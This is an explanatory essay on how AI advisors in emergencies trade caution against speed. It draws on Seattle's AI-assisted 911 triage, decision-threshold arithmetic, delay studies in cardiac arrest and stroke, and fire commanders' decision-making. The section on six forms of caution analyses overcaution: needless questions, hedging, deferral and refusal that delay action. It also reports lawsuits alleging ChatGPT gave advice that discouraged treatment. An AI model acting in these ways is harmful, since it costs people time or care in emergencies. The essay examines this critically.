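# Caution and speed in AI advice during emergencies

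## What an AI advisor does in an emergency, and what caution costs

AI systems now advise people in emergencies. Members of the public type symptoms into chatbots, software prompts the dispatchers who answer emergency calls, and some ambulance crews, doctors and control rooms have their own tools. An AI advisor is any AI system that tells a person what is happening or recommends what to do, while the person or an organisation makes the decision. It can do harm by giving a wrong answer on weak evidence or a right answer too late. Reducing both dangers at once is hard, because most measures that make an answer more reliable also delay or weaken it. Caution here refers to these measures.

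Advice can't help someone who is still waiting for it, as a case from Seattle shows. On April 8, 2022, Pamela Hogan, aged 71, called 911, the US emergency number, about knee pain. The emergency service passed her to a nurse line, a telephone service for less urgent medical calls, and she waited more than ten hours for a nurse to call back. She was found dead at home weeks later. Her estate is suing the city, according to The Next Web's *Seattle has been using AI to listen to every 911 medical call* (2026). No AI prompted the decision to transfer her, since Seattle's dispatchers began receiving live AI prompts more than a year later. It is still not known whether a faster callback would have saved her.

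### What makes an emergency fast-moving

In a fast-moving emergency, the harm grows while people decide what to do. A fire spreads, and a wounded patient keeps bleeding. People also lose options. Fire can block a road by one o'clock that villagers could have used to escape at noon, and some treatments work only in the first hours of an illness.

A problem can be severe without being urgent. Many cancers are grave, yet taking a week to get a second opinion often changes little, because the same treatments are still available afterward. In such cases, more information is nearly always worth having. When the situation is changing, the facts behind an answer become outdated while someone is working on it, and a plan that was right at minute two may be wrong at minute ten.

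### The roles AI advisors have

Chatbots have the widest reach. Over 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness each week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health*. Emergencies are presumably a small part of that count, which also includes questions about diets and sore backs. Still, OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that seven in ten healthcare conversations on ChatGPT happen outside normal clinic hours, when a worried person can go to an emergency department, ring a phone line or wait for morning. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) describes patients entering symptoms to help them decide whether to wait for an appointment or seek emergency care. In a poll by KFF, a US health policy research organisation, 32% of adults had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year, and most of those users wanted quick advice,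 according to KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026).

AI can also advise the dispatcher who takes an emergency call. In Seattle, software from Corti, a Copenhagen company, processes every medical 911 call as it happens. Since December 2023 it has prompted dispatchers to send certain callers to a nurse line that operates from Texas, though the dispatcher makes the final decision. Referrals to the nurse line have risen 32% since then, according to a fire department spokesperson, who corrected the medical director's earlier figure of 50%. The increase doesn't show how many prompts dispatchers rejected, so it can't support The Next Web's interpretation that they follow the prompts more often than not. It also doesn't show how many of the people they diverted needed an ambulance.

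Doctors and ambulance crews have clinical decision support, which helps with diagnosis and treatment. *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Open Evidence, which grounds its answers in the clinical literature. The paper lists such language-model tools as one of four kinds of AI that matter in ambulance work. The other three are predictive models, which estimate risk from vital signs or a heart tracing; vision systems, which analyse images; and speech systems, which transcribe and interpret what callers say. A machine that carries out a fixed procedure, such as an automatic chest-compression device, counts as automation rather than AI.

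An incident commander runs the response to an emergency and decides where crews go and when they pull out. An AI assistant advising the commander would combine field reports and sensor data into one picture and suggest the next move. Some of this data is already available. CISA (2025), the US government's cybersecurity and infrastructure agency, describes wildfire sensors that alert 911 staff to a possible fire and can share thermal images. These images could show a commander the fire earlier, but they come without a recommendation about what to do.

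The same agency gives an example of a control-room assistant in Hamilton County, Tennessee, where software detects keywords in live 911 calls and alerts a supervisor to critical incidents. The supervisor can then monitor the call. Power grid operators also work in control rooms, often with much shorter deadlines.

For timing, these roles differ in who has to review the advice before anyone acts on it. A person alone with a chatbot can act on a good answer at once, but has nobody to catch a bad one. A dispatcher or supervisor may catch the error, but each extra person has to notice the advice, understand it and agree with it while the emergency continues.

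### How far adoption has gone

The newest figures for emergency call centres date from December 2026. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports on the State of AI in Public Safety survey of 740 emergency communications professionals, in which 42% of 911 centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI. The share with AI in live use must be lower than 42% if any of those centres were still only evaluating it. Respondents wanted AI to start with routine work such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls, and they broadly agreed that it will never replace human public safety workers.

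In a 2025 survey, 42% of centres had no AI yet but were interested. Built In's *What the Future of Human-AI Collaboration Looks Like for Emergency Response* describes how adopters were using it. A quarter used real-time transcription, 19% used AI translation, and 10% were piloting automated triage or virtual assistants. Triage means sorting cases by urgency, so only that last group had brought AI close to the decision about who gets help first. But when asked what would most relieve their workload, 49% of respondents named automated triage, second to translation at 55%.

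Local deployments mostly fit this order. Snohomish County, north of Seattle, has put more than 220,000 non-emergency calls through an AI system called Ava. Kitsap County uses the same company's system on a new non-emergency line, The Next Web reports. Seattle has gone further by using Corti's software on calls that may turn out to be life-threatening.

Hou and colleagues interviewed 25 US ambulance clinicians, from municipal, private and volunteer organisations, about the technology they use now and the AI they could imagine using. The clinicians saw possible gains in triage accuracy, coordination and training. They worried about law and privacy, technical reliability, advice that misses the context of a scene, their professional autonomy and added friction in their work. Twenty-five interviews cannot establish how common these views are, and people are often poor judges of tools they have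 not yet used. The concern about friction is consistent with earlier research reviewed in the study, which found that emergency medicine staff often disregarded tools that seemed cumbersome or time-consuming. Staff may therefore ignore a slow AI advisor even if its answers are good.

The study also explains why crews carefully guard their own understanding of a scene. Ambulance teams coordinate through situational awareness, which means noticing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. People who passively monitor an automated system notice its failures later than people who are doing the task themselves. An advisor that supplies one step at a time can give a paramedic the correct next action but no sense of how the patient's condition is likely to change. Crews therefore need advice that arrives early and doesn't weaken their own understanding of the patient's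 condition.

### Six forms of caution

Suppose a 58-year-old man tells a chatbot at 11 p.m. that his chest has felt tight for twenty minutes. The chatbot can be cautious in six ways, each with its own drawback.

An AI advisor can gather evidence, for instance by looking up medical guidance or waiting for a reading from the user's watch. The delay may be a second for a database lookup and several minutes if the user has to find a blood-pressure cuff. Some of this work can happen before an emergency. In July 2026 OpenAI announced a dedicated space in ChatGPT for medical records (CBS News, *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?*). If a record is already on file, no one has to search for it during the emergency. OpenAI links reliability to this kind of context in a passage that Axios quotes.

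When an AI advisor thinks longer, it does more computation on the same facts. The answer may improve, but in the meantime the man has nothing to act on. He also doesn't know how long the silence will last, so he can't tell whether to wait or pick up the phone.

The software can ask a question almost instantly, but the man has to read it, work out whether the pain really does spread to his arm, and type a reply with shaking hands. A run of calm questions may also make him think he has time to answer them.

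Hedging makes advice less clear. *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026) opens with a chatbot suggesting that a rash could be either of two diseases, and with most rashes that does little damage. But a man with chest pain who is told he has "indigestion or a heart attack" still doesn't know what to do. It is much more useful to tell him that this may be nothing serious but he should call an ambulance now, because then only the diagnosis is uncertain and the instruction is clear. Clarity matters more under stress, even for professionals. In a simulated cardiac case that Hou and colleagues cite, highly stressed paramedics still carried out well-rehearsed checklist actions, but their communication, recall of the case and overall performance got worse.

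Deferral leaves the decision to a human or a higher authority. The delay it causes depends on how soon that person can take over and how much the patient has to repeat. Advising the man to check with his doctor defers to someone who is probably asleep. The ten hours lost in Hogan's case resulted from a deferral, though one made by people. Telling the man to call an ambulance is a recommendation to act, and help sets out as soon as he follows it.

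Refusing is the fastest response, but it gives the man the least help. He has to start over somewhere else unless the refusal includes the number to call.

An AI advisor delays its answer when it gathers evidence, thinks or asks questions. When it hedges, defers or refuses, it can reply instantly, but the user then takes longer to act, and measurements of the software's response time miss that delay. An advisor that looks quick in testing can therefore be slow by the only measure that matters to the patient, the time until somebody acts. These delays can also add up, as when a system asks three questions, thinks for a minute and then suggests seeing a doctor.

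Caution can still be worth the delay. One good question may distinguish a strained muscle from a heart attack. But a question is useful only if a likely reply would change what the man should do next, so there is no reason to ask it if every plausible answer leads to calling an ambulance.

### Acting wrongly and acting too late

Acting wrongly means doing something harmful or something the situation did not call for. Acting too late means doing the right thing after it can no longer help, or never doing it. The two can overlap. For example, under-triage means rating a case as less urgent than it is. This mistake makes the patient wait longer than they should.

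Wrong advice is easier to take to court than delay caused by caution. In July 2026 a Florida man sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT's advice discouraged him from getting treatment and nearly led to his death after a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. In October the family of a Seattle woman who died from epilepsy after tapering off her medication also sued the company, alleging that the AI gave dangerous and inaccurate advice. Tanatarova reports both suits, which are only allegations so far. The alleged harm in the Florida case came largely from lost time, but the man can still point to particular advice. If ChatGPT had instead asked him four sensible questions and suggested seeing a doctor, he might have lost as many hours without being told anything false.

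Harm from acting late is harder to see than harm from acting wrongly. Proving that a delay did harm requires showing what would have happened with earlier action, which nobody observed. The damage also looks like the emergency itself. If a patient dies of a clot after a delay, the cause of death is still the clot, whereas a wrong drug may leave evidence of its own. Delay can also build up across several people and systems. On a diverted call in Seattle, the caller describes the problem, software issues a prompt, a dispatcher decides, and the nurse line takes over. Each step can be reasonable and the caller can still wait far too long.

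Often nobody keeps the records that would expose the problem. In KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026), Seattle's fire chief, Harold Scoggins, confirmed that dispatchers make the final decision on nurse-line referrals, and acknowledged that the department does not track those calls all the way through. FireRescue1's *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* (2026) reports that in September 2026, almost three years after the prompts began running, city officials were still only considering whether to track ambulance wait times. A 2019 memo had warned that AI could introduce bias based on accent, disability and race, and FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026) reports that experts want the city to suspend the tool until it completes a public evaluation. Such bias would be particularly hard to catch without timings, because a caller whose accent the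 software misread might get a slower or lesser response with no visible mistake to report.

Hogan's estate went to court over a delay, so slow responses can also bring blame. But that delay was extreme, at ten hours, and had a clear beginning. Nobody is likely to sue over the two minutes a clarifying question took, even if the delay changed the outcome. An organisation that expects blame for wrong answers but not for slow ones has a strong incentive to add another question or disclaimer.

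Acting quickly can also harm people, and they too are hard to see. "We only have so many units in the station," Scoggins said of Seattle's crews, and the department said it adopted the tool because calls were rising. Over-triage, rating a case as more urgent than it is, sends a crew to a patient who could have waited, and the next caller with a stopped heart may have to wait instead. An advisor that always recommended an ambulance would protect the person it was advising but put others, whom it never hears from, at greater risk. How sure it should be before recommending action, its action threshold, therefore depends on how much a minute's delay would harm both this patient and the next one.

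## When to act and when to wait: the arithmetic of delay

A first estimate of when to act needs only two numbers: the cost of acting, C, and the loss that acting would prevent, L. Suppose the action costs C whether or not the danger is real, and prevents the loss completely. If the probability of danger is p, doing nothing leads to an average loss of pL. Acting is therefore better on average when C is less than pL, or equivalently when p is greater than C/L. A homeowner who can spend $500 on shutters to prevent $10,000 of storm damage should put them up once the chance of the storm exceeds 5%.

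This is the cost-loss model. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI weather model, traces it to work from 1952 and uses it to judge what a forecast is worth to people with different ratios of C to L. Following the rule often means preparing for something that probably won't happen. With a threshold of 5%, as many as 19 in 20 preparations could prove unnecessary even if nobody made a mistake.

*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) applies the same rule to the choice between releasing an answer and sending it for review. If the answer has a 30% chance of being faulty, review is worthwhile when the loss from review is 20% of the loss it would prevent, but not when it is 40%. In an emergency, the loss from review has to include the harm to the person waiting for the answer, which may be most of it.

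### What waiting is worth

The simple rule compares acting now with never acting, but people can usually also wait and learn more. *A dynamic decision model applied to hurricane landfall* makes this criticism of the usual analysis of hurricane preparation, which gives no value to waiting even though forecasts get more accurate as the storm approaches. Regnier (2008), in *Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty*, argues that officials would make better evacuation decisions if they had estimates of the value of waiting.

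Whether to wait depends on two quantities. The first is the value of information, which is how much another observation would improve the decision, on average, if it were available immediately. The second is the benefit lost for each minute that action is delayed. Waiting makes sense only if the value of the information exceeds the total benefit lost while getting it.

In an invented example, a household lives beside a river that may flood. Staying through a flood would mean a loss of 100, in units that combine danger to life with damage to property. Evacuating itself would mean a loss of 5. Leaving now would avert 90% of the flood loss. In 30 minutes a gauge upstream will show for certain whether the flood is coming, but by then the roads will be worse and leaving will avert only 50%.

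If the family leaves now, it loses 5 by leaving and another 10 if the flood comes. With a flood probability of p, its expected loss is 5 + 10p. If it waits, it leaves only when the gauge shows a flood, and then loses 5 by leaving and 50 to the flood, for an expected loss of 55p. The two are equal when 45p = 5, so the family should leave now if p exceeds about 0.11.

| Chance of flood | Leave now | Wait, if leaving late averts 50% | Wait, if leaving late averts 80% | Never leave |
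|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.5 | 2.75 | 1.25 | 5 |
| 10% | 6 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 20% | 7 | 11 | 5 | 20 |
| 50% | 10 | 27.5 | 12.5 | 50 |

If a late departure still averted 80% of the loss, the expected loss from waiting would be only 25p and the threshold would rise to about 0.33. The threshold triples only because the escape route gets worse more slowly, since the river, the gauge and the cost of evacuating are the same in both versions.

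In this example, a gauge reading helps a family that would otherwise leave now only if no flood is coming, when it saves them a needless trip. The value of an instant reading is therefore 5(1 − p). Waiting half an hour for the reading adds a loss of 40 if the flood comes, or 40p on average. At a 20% chance of flood, the wait adds an average loss of 8, while the information saves an average of 4.

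A quicker reading could still be worth having. If the losses build up evenly over the half hour, waiting for the gauge is worthwhile for up to 15 minutes when the chance of flood is 20%, but for less than four minutes when it is 50% and about 25 seconds when it is 90%. An advisor that spends the same time checking every case, including the time a model spends thinking, will therefore be slowest relative to the need when danger is most likely.

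Real gauges make mistakes. If this one misses one flood in five, waiting leads to a loss of 55 in four floods out of five and 100 in the other, an average of 64. The threshold for leaving now then falls from 0.11 to 0.09. If the gauge misses half of all floods, the threshold is 0.07. A gauge that wrongly showed a flood on one dry occasion in five would also lower the threshold to about 0.09, because the family would sometimes make a needless trip even if they waited. An unreliable check is therefore a reason to leave sooner, although people who distrust their information often want more of it before they move.

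### When to stop collecting evidence

*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derived a version of this rule for doctors, with two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold and treats above the upper one, in both cases without ordering a test. Testing makes sense only between the two, where the result could change the decision, just as a chatbot should ask only questions that could change its advice. The National Academies give the example of an exercise test that would put the probability of disease at 98% if abnormal and 76% if normal. A doctor who would treat at 76% doesn't need the test, because either result would lead to treatment.

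Evidence in an emergency tends to arrive in pieces, so people have to decide after each one whether to act or wait for more. The statistician Abraham Wald studied a similar problem in wartime weapons testing, where a trial of thousands of rounds could continue long after an experienced officer had seen which method was better. In *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (1945), Wald set out a plan for collecting evidence only until it is strong enough to support a choice.

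Sequential testing starts with the odds of danger. Each new observation multiplies the odds by how much more likely that observation is if the danger is real than if it isn't. Suppose the odds of a flood are 1 to 9, and the river then rises in a way that is three times as likely before a flood as at other times. The odds become 1 to 3, and a second, independent reading of the same kind makes them even. The observer acts if the odds reach an upper bound, stands down if they fall to a lower bound, and otherwise takes another reading. Setting the bounds further apart reduces errors but lengthens the wait. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that, for a choice between two simple hypotheses, no other test with equal or lower error rates needs fewer observations on average.

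Fixed bounds suit a situation without a deadline. Frazier and Yu, in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, added a deadline whose exact time the observer doesn't know. Their model assigns a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, a small penalty for each unit of time, and a penalty of at least 0.5 for missing the deadline. They proved that, for a large class of deadlines, the bounds should narrow as time passes and eventually meet, at which point the observer should answer with whatever evidence there is. The bounds narrow because each new observation is only as informative as the last, while the risk of missing the deadline while waiting for it grows.

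The condition on the penalty for missing the deadline matters because a guess between two options need be wrong no more than half the time, so its expected loss is at most 0.5. If the penalty were smaller than that, an uncertain observer might do better to let time run out, and the bounds could widen instead.

The point where the bounds meet depends on the loss from each kind of error. Frazier and Yu gave both errors the same loss, so their bounds converge on even odds. In the flood example, the meeting point is much lower. At the half-hour mark, if the gauge has failed and no more readings are coming, the family should leave whenever the chance of flood is above 10%, since leaving carries a loss of 5 and averts a loss of 50 in a flood.

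A deadline on its own doesn't encourage speed. *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (2026) analyses tests that earn the same reward for a detection at any time up to a fixed deadline. For measurements that follow a bell curve, the best test under that reward never reports a detection before the deadline. Similarly, if developers give an AI advisor full marks for any answer within five minutes, it has no incentive to answer within one minute, even though a patient may be getting worse in the meantime.

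*Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk* (Li, Beck and colleagues, 2026) applies sequential reasoning to the closure of a damaged bridge. At each step, the method compares the cost of closing the bridge now with the expected cost of keeping it open, taking more sensor readings and deciding again. The paper tests the method on records from a steel bridge in Sweden where a structural member had cracked. For the two sensors near the crack, the best threshold for closure was a failure risk of about 6 in 10,000. The threshold fell as the direct costs of a collapse rose relative to indirect costs such as detours. The test was retrospective, and the calculation used five later sets of readings that an operator would not yet have had, so it demonstrates the procedure but does not show how well it would have worked at the time.

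### Actions that people can undo

A family that leaves too early in a flood can drive home again, but one that stays too long may have no second chance. The flood example misses this difference because it treats leaving as final. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher brought the difference into economics with *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). In their case, an owner who preserves wild land can still build on it later, after learning more about what it is worth, while an owner who builds gives up that choice. Keeping the choice open has its own value, called option value, which an estimate based only on today's information leaves out.

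The prospect of learning more can favour acting at once, although people often use it as an argument for waiting. Fisher and Hanemann (1986) showed this in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, where they considered pollution that will permanently damage a lake unless someone controls it in time. They call a period critical if the authorities, having let it pass without acting, could never again expect control to be worthwhile. Nobody can use information that arrives after that, so the prospect of learning more strengthens the case for acting during the critical period. If the damage becomes permanent only after a lag, that prospect can strengthen or weaken the case, since there is still time to learn something and respond.

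Waiting is also useful only if it brings information that people can act on. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* notes that delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved. Dispatchers who keep a caller on the line hoping for certainty may gain nothing if only a scan could provide it.

Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that irreversibility is poorly defined, because time runs in one direction and every loss is in a sense irreversible. For example, a frail patient can die during an evacuation. The decision should depend on how much of each mistake people could repair and how difficult the repair would be.

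Partial actions keep choices open at a smaller loss. Crews can move ambulances closer, and officials can warn people to get ready. In the flood example, suppose the family packs the car now, at a loss of 1, so that a late departure averts 80% of the flood loss instead of 50%. Its expected loss is then 1 + 25p. Packing beats waiting once the chance of flood passes about 3%, and leaving immediately becomes better only above about 27%. At 20%, where leaving was the better choice in the earlier calculation, the family should now pack and watch the gauge. An advisor that can recommend only "leave" or "stay" will miss the best option over most of that range.

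*What Is Six Hours Worth?* makes a related argument about tropical storms. If preparations take less time, officials can wait for better forecasts before deciding, which reduces the expected total of preparation costs and storm damage.

### How quickly delay does harm

Researchers have measured the effect of delay in some medical emergencies. In cardiac arrest the heart stops pumping blood, and in some patients an electric shock can restore a working rhythm. Stieglis, Verkaik and colleagues (2024), in *Association Between Delay to First Shock and Successful First-Shock Ventricular Fibrillation Termination*, studied 3,723 Dutch patients who had such a rhythm and whose collapse was witnessed. When the first shock came less than six minutes after the emergency call, it stopped the abnormal rhythm in 93% of patients. After more than 16 minutes, it did so in 75%. Each additional minute was associated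 with a 6% lower probability of surviving to leave hospital. This reduction is proportional, so if it stays constant, a five-minute delay lowers the probability by about 27% and a ten-minute delay by about 46%.

*Cardiac Arrest* repeats a higher, commonly quoted figure, that survival falls by about 10% for every minute without intervention. In the Dutch study, by contrast, bystanders or first responders had started resuscitation on 84% of patients before the ambulance crew arrived, and chest compressions slow the damage. The study also included only patients who still had a rhythm that a shock could treat. That rhythm becomes less common with time, so the study may understate the harm from a long delay.

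*Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* reports that irreversible brain injury accelerates after about four minutes without blood flow if nobody starts resuscitation. It counts slow recognition and a late emergency call among the avoidable delays. An AI advisor could shorten both delays, or lengthen them by asking another question.

Delay does its harm more slowly in a stroke. When a clot blocks a large artery in the brain, doctors can remove it in a procedure called thrombectomy. *A Bayesian conditional probability simulation framework for pre-hospital stroke transport decisions* cites an analysis of 390 patients in whom the procedure substantially restored blood flow. In that analysis, each hour of delay cut the odds of a better outcome by 16%, and the treatment had a detectable benefit for up to 7 hours 18 minutes after symptoms began. *Success with incrementally faster times to endovascular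 therapy (SWIFT-EVT)*, which pooled several studies, found that each hour saved raised the odds of functional independence by 22 to 25%. *Quality of life and cost consequence of delays in endovascular treatment*, which modeled Chinese patients, estimated that they lost an average of about 165 days of healthy life from an hour's delay.

These curves are only approximate. In *Reducing delay to endovascular reperfusion after relocating a thrombolysis unit*, a Danish study, every extra ten minutes between the scan and restored blood flow multiplied the odds of a better outcome by 0.95. Over an hour that would compound to about 0.74, a steeper fall than in the larger analysis. Qiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Treatment time metrics and functional outcomes after endovascular thrombectomy*, caution that trials select their patients carefully and may not reflect routine care. Two trials found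 benefits well beyond six hours, in one case up to 24, but doctors had used brain imaging to choose patients who could still gain from treatment, so the results don't show that other patients can wait that long.

Even so, delay matters much more in a cardiac arrest than in a stroke. Two minutes of questions would lower the probability of surviving a cardiac arrest by about 12%, and the odds of a better outcome after a stroke by around 0.6%, though the comparison is rough because probabilities and odds are different measures. A question that distinguishes a stroke from a migraine may be well worth two minutes, but the same delay could be disastrous if the caller is describing someone who has stopped breathing. An advisor that doesn't yet know which emergency it faces has to give weight to the faster one.

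### Uncertain probabilities and disputed values

The rule needs a probability, and people in an emergency may have only a rough range, which is sometimes enough. If the family by the river puts the chance of flood between 15% and 40%, the whole range is above the original threshold of 11%, so it should leave. *Every pooling rule has its world* explains that an inaccurate probability adds to the cost only if it leads to a different action than the true probability would. A range of 5% to 30% is harder, because it includes the threshold. The family can still compare the two possible mistakes, since leaving needlessly costs 5 and waiting costs an extra 40 if the flood comes. But it also needs some estimate of the probability, because the comparison alone would have it leave every time it rained.

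A precise figure can also be wrong. If an AI advisor gives a risk of 10% but the event follows 20% of such warnings, a user who applies the rule to the stated figure will act too late. Published tests can hide this problem. *MW-Nowcast* (2026) uses the cost-loss model to score its six-hour forecasts of extreme rain. For each ratio of cost to loss, it tries the available probability cut-offs and reports the best score. A person using the forecast has to choose a cut-off before the rain arrives and may do worse.

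People who agree on how likely a disease is may still disagree about what to do. Ebell, Locatelli and Senn (2015), in *A novel approach to the determination of clinical decision thresholds*, gave 200 clinicians descriptions of patients with randomly varied probabilities of disease. For acute coronary syndrome, a group of conditions that includes heart attacks, Swiss doctors were ready to treat at a probability of 58% and American doctors at 76%. For influenza, American doctors began testing at 4.5% and Swiss doctors at 32%. The researchers suggest that differences between the two healthcare systems may explain these gaps. An AI advisor with a single threshold would therefore be too hasty for one group of doctors and too slow for the other.

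Li and colleagues' threshold for the Swedish bridge depends on valuing each life lost at €1.67 million, a figure few people crossing the bridge would expect to find in the calculation. The burden of leaving also differs between households that face the same flood. A family with a car and relatives nearby can leave easily and at little expense, while leaving may be much harder and more expensive for someone who uses a wheelchair and has no transport. They may therefore need different instructions even if they use the same forecast.

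### False alarms and later compliance

So far, the only loss from a false alarm has been one wasted trip. If a false alarm also makes people less willing to leave next time, the loss is larger and the threshold should be higher. Suppose one false alarm would lead one household in twenty to ignore the next warning of a real flood. Each such household would lose 100 instead of the 15 it would have lost by leaving promptly, so the false alarm adds an average loss of 4.25. The threshold for leaving now would then rise from 0.11 to 0.19. An effect of that size would justify waiting for the gauge in many cases where the family would otherwise go.

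Evidence for this "cry wolf" effect is mixed. *Cry Wolf Effect?* reports that, on average, 75% of US tornado warnings are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* notes that theory and intuition both predict an effect, but that earlier research had found little sign of one. It tested for the effect by comparing casualties across parts of the US with different false-alarm rates. Centives' *Tornado False Alarms* summarises research that found tornadoes killed more people where false alarms were common. That fits the theory, though such places may also differ in housing or in how many tornadoes strike at night.

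Experiments avoid that problem but replace real storms with artificial choices. The psychologists LeClerc and Joslyn ran one at the University of Washington, and Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) presents it as evidence that false alarms reduce compliance. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) also concludes that when a hazard has many false alarms, warnings about it become less effective over time at prompting early action. A cry-wolf effect therefore seems likely, but these findings don't establish how much a single false alarm reduces compliance, which the calculation requires.

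Raising the threshold is one remedy, but it delays some real warnings. Better explanations may preserve trust with less delay. According to the UCL centre, agencies can reduce scepticism by being open with the public. PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports a similar lesson from LeClerc and Joslyn's experiment. Someone who hears "a one in five chance of flooding, so leave now" has less reason to feel deceived if the river doesn't flood.

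Losing trust in alarms can also make people delay. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes the town of Carnation, where an evacuation siren has repeatedly gone off by mistake. One resident, Becker, told Nautilus that if the siren sounded again, she would feel a rush of panic and then wait to find out whether it was real. "Waiting is probably not the right decision," she said, "but I just don't trust it anymore."

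## How experienced commanders decide fast, and why they sometimes stall

The flood example compared the expected losses of several options. Experienced fire commanders seldom compare options at all. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 US fire officers, averaging 23 years of experience, about fires and rescues that had tested them. The US Army funded the work to help design computer aids for its own commanders.

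Each officer described an incident from start to finish. The interviewers then rebuilt the timeline and asked about every point at which the officer could have acted differently. They identified 156 of these decision points in 32 incidents.

At 127 of the 156 decision points, commanders recognised a familiar type of situation and knew from experience what to do. They compared options at fewer than 12% of the points. The researchers had expected them to save time by comparing only two options, and had thought even that was a radical idea. By the commanders' own estimates, they made 78% of the decisions in under a minute.

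One very different fire broke out in midwinter at an oil pumping station and took a week to contain. The local crews had never seen anything like it, and one commander recalled, "Our heads were like stone." The crews spent two days trying to work out what to do and a third day only planning. They succeeded largely because they brought in consultants who had handled fires of that size.

| How the commander reached the decision | Pumping station fire | All other incidents |
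|---|---|---|
| Recognised a familiar type of situation | 10 | 117 |
| Compared options | 8 | 10 |
| Worked out a new option | 4 | 7 |

Commanders therefore seem to compare options mainly when they don't recognise the situation. The pumping station crews also had more time and made decisions in groups, so unfamiliarity may not explain the whole difference.

The numbers are less reliable than they look because the officers were reconstructing their thoughts from memory, and they rarely felt they had made a decision at all. When they couldn't name an alternative, the interviewers sometimes suggested one. The time estimates also leave out the time commanders spent making sense of the scene, which may have been the larger part of the work. Klein and colleagues studied how the officers decided but didn't score whether they were right, and they presented their model as a hypothesis.

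Later research also suggests that responders rarely compare several options systematically, and often rely on experience and a quick reading of the scene. *Decision-Making in Emergency Response Organisations* (Kern, Hüttenbrenner and colleagues, 2026) cites Cohen-Hatton, Butler and Honey's 2015 study of UK fire commanders at real incidents as evidence for this.

### From recognition to action

Klein and colleagues called this process a recognition-primed decision. The commander matches cues, such as the colour of the smoke or the feel of a roof underfoot, to a type of situation learned from many earlier fires. The commander then knows which goals are realistic, what to expect next and what people usually do in that situation. Next, the commander imagines carrying out the usual action. If the imagined action works, the commander gives the order. If it doesn't, the commander modifies it, or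 rejects it and imagines the next most typical one.

At one car crash, the roof supports had snapped, none of the doors worked and the driver was trapped inside, unconscious. Firefighters were yelling for the hydraulic cutters, the standard tool. The officer in charge saw the broken supports and realised that the crew could push the roof off instead and lift the driver out. He spent a few seconds imagining the lift, including the angle and how to support the driver's back. He went through it again, found no problem and gave the order, and the rescue succeeded.

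A commander who takes the first workable option always has something ready to do, but may also never think of a better one. In one rescue, a semi-conscious woman was hanging face down from the supports of a sign at a highway overpass. The commander considered four options, one after another, in less than a minute. He rejected two standard rescue devices because they attach from the front, and he couldn't think of a simple way to adapt the second. He then chose a ladder belt, which firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders and which fastens from behind. The belt was too big for her, and she slipped through it into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The commander realised only afterward that he should have used a rope.

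A commander can discover a mistake by noticing when something he expected doesn't happen. At a plastics factory, a commander aimed his hoses at what he thought was the heart of the fire. If he was right, the smoke should have turned whitish within 30 to 60 seconds. It didn't, so he concluded that the fire was burning further inside.

In another case, a crew was spraying water on a fire at the back of a house, with little effect, while the house grew very hot and strangely quiet. The officer didn't know why, but he ordered everyone out. Within a minute the floor collapsed, because the main fire was in the basement. He credited a sixth sense. Klein and colleagues think he had noticed that the heat, the quiet and the water's weak effect didn't fit together.

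In both cases, the commander acted on a first diagnosis and learned from the result. This can be faster than investigating first. At a restaurant fire, by contrast, a commander went down to a lower basement alone to look before ordering any hoses. He had to climb several flights of stairs to fetch a crew and lead it back down while the fire kept burning. But acting first is safe only if the commander can spot a mistake before it causes harm, and the crew in the house had about a minute to spare.

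### Deliberating until the chance has gone

Experienced people can also fail to act. Power and Alison (2019), in *Decision inertia in critical incidents*, describe decision makers who loop between assessing the situation, thinking of options and evaluating them until the opportunity has passed. They call this decision inertia when deliberation continues even though no more useful information is available. In the flood example's terms, the value of information has fallen to zero while the harm from delay keeps growing.

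Power and Alison found that these commanders are acutely aware of what will happen if they fail to decide, and that this awareness makes them deliberate even harder. They aren't avoiding the choice. They may look diligent to others, since asking for another report is a normal part of the job.

*Decision inertia* (Alison, Power and colleagues, 2015), the largest study of the problem, followed 194 participants from 14 agencies, including the police, fire and ambulance services and the military, through a two-day training exercise that simulated an aeroplane crash over a city. Each agency's participants sat in their own room and received information suited to their roles. The researchers analysed who communicated with whom and about what, and five experts reviewed the turning points.

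Agencies communicated less with one another when a problem involved several agencies and had no deadline or overarching goal. Participants instead sought redundant information within their own agency, which delayed decisions and action.

*How time pressure improves decision making in emergencies* (Fradera, 2015) reports that the researchers concentrated on six critical issues. When an issue needed a response from more than two agencies, successful action was more likely if people felt time pressure. One issue, the handover from the emergency services to the local authority, had no clear deadline, but the strategy unit had made it an explicit goal. Agencies communicated well about it and began planning early, so a clear goal may partly make up for a missing deadline.

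This was a single exercise, and nobody assigned deadlines or goals to the issues at random, so the urgent issues may have been easier for other reasons. Fradera reasonably suggests that artificial deadlines could help, but the exercise didn't test this.

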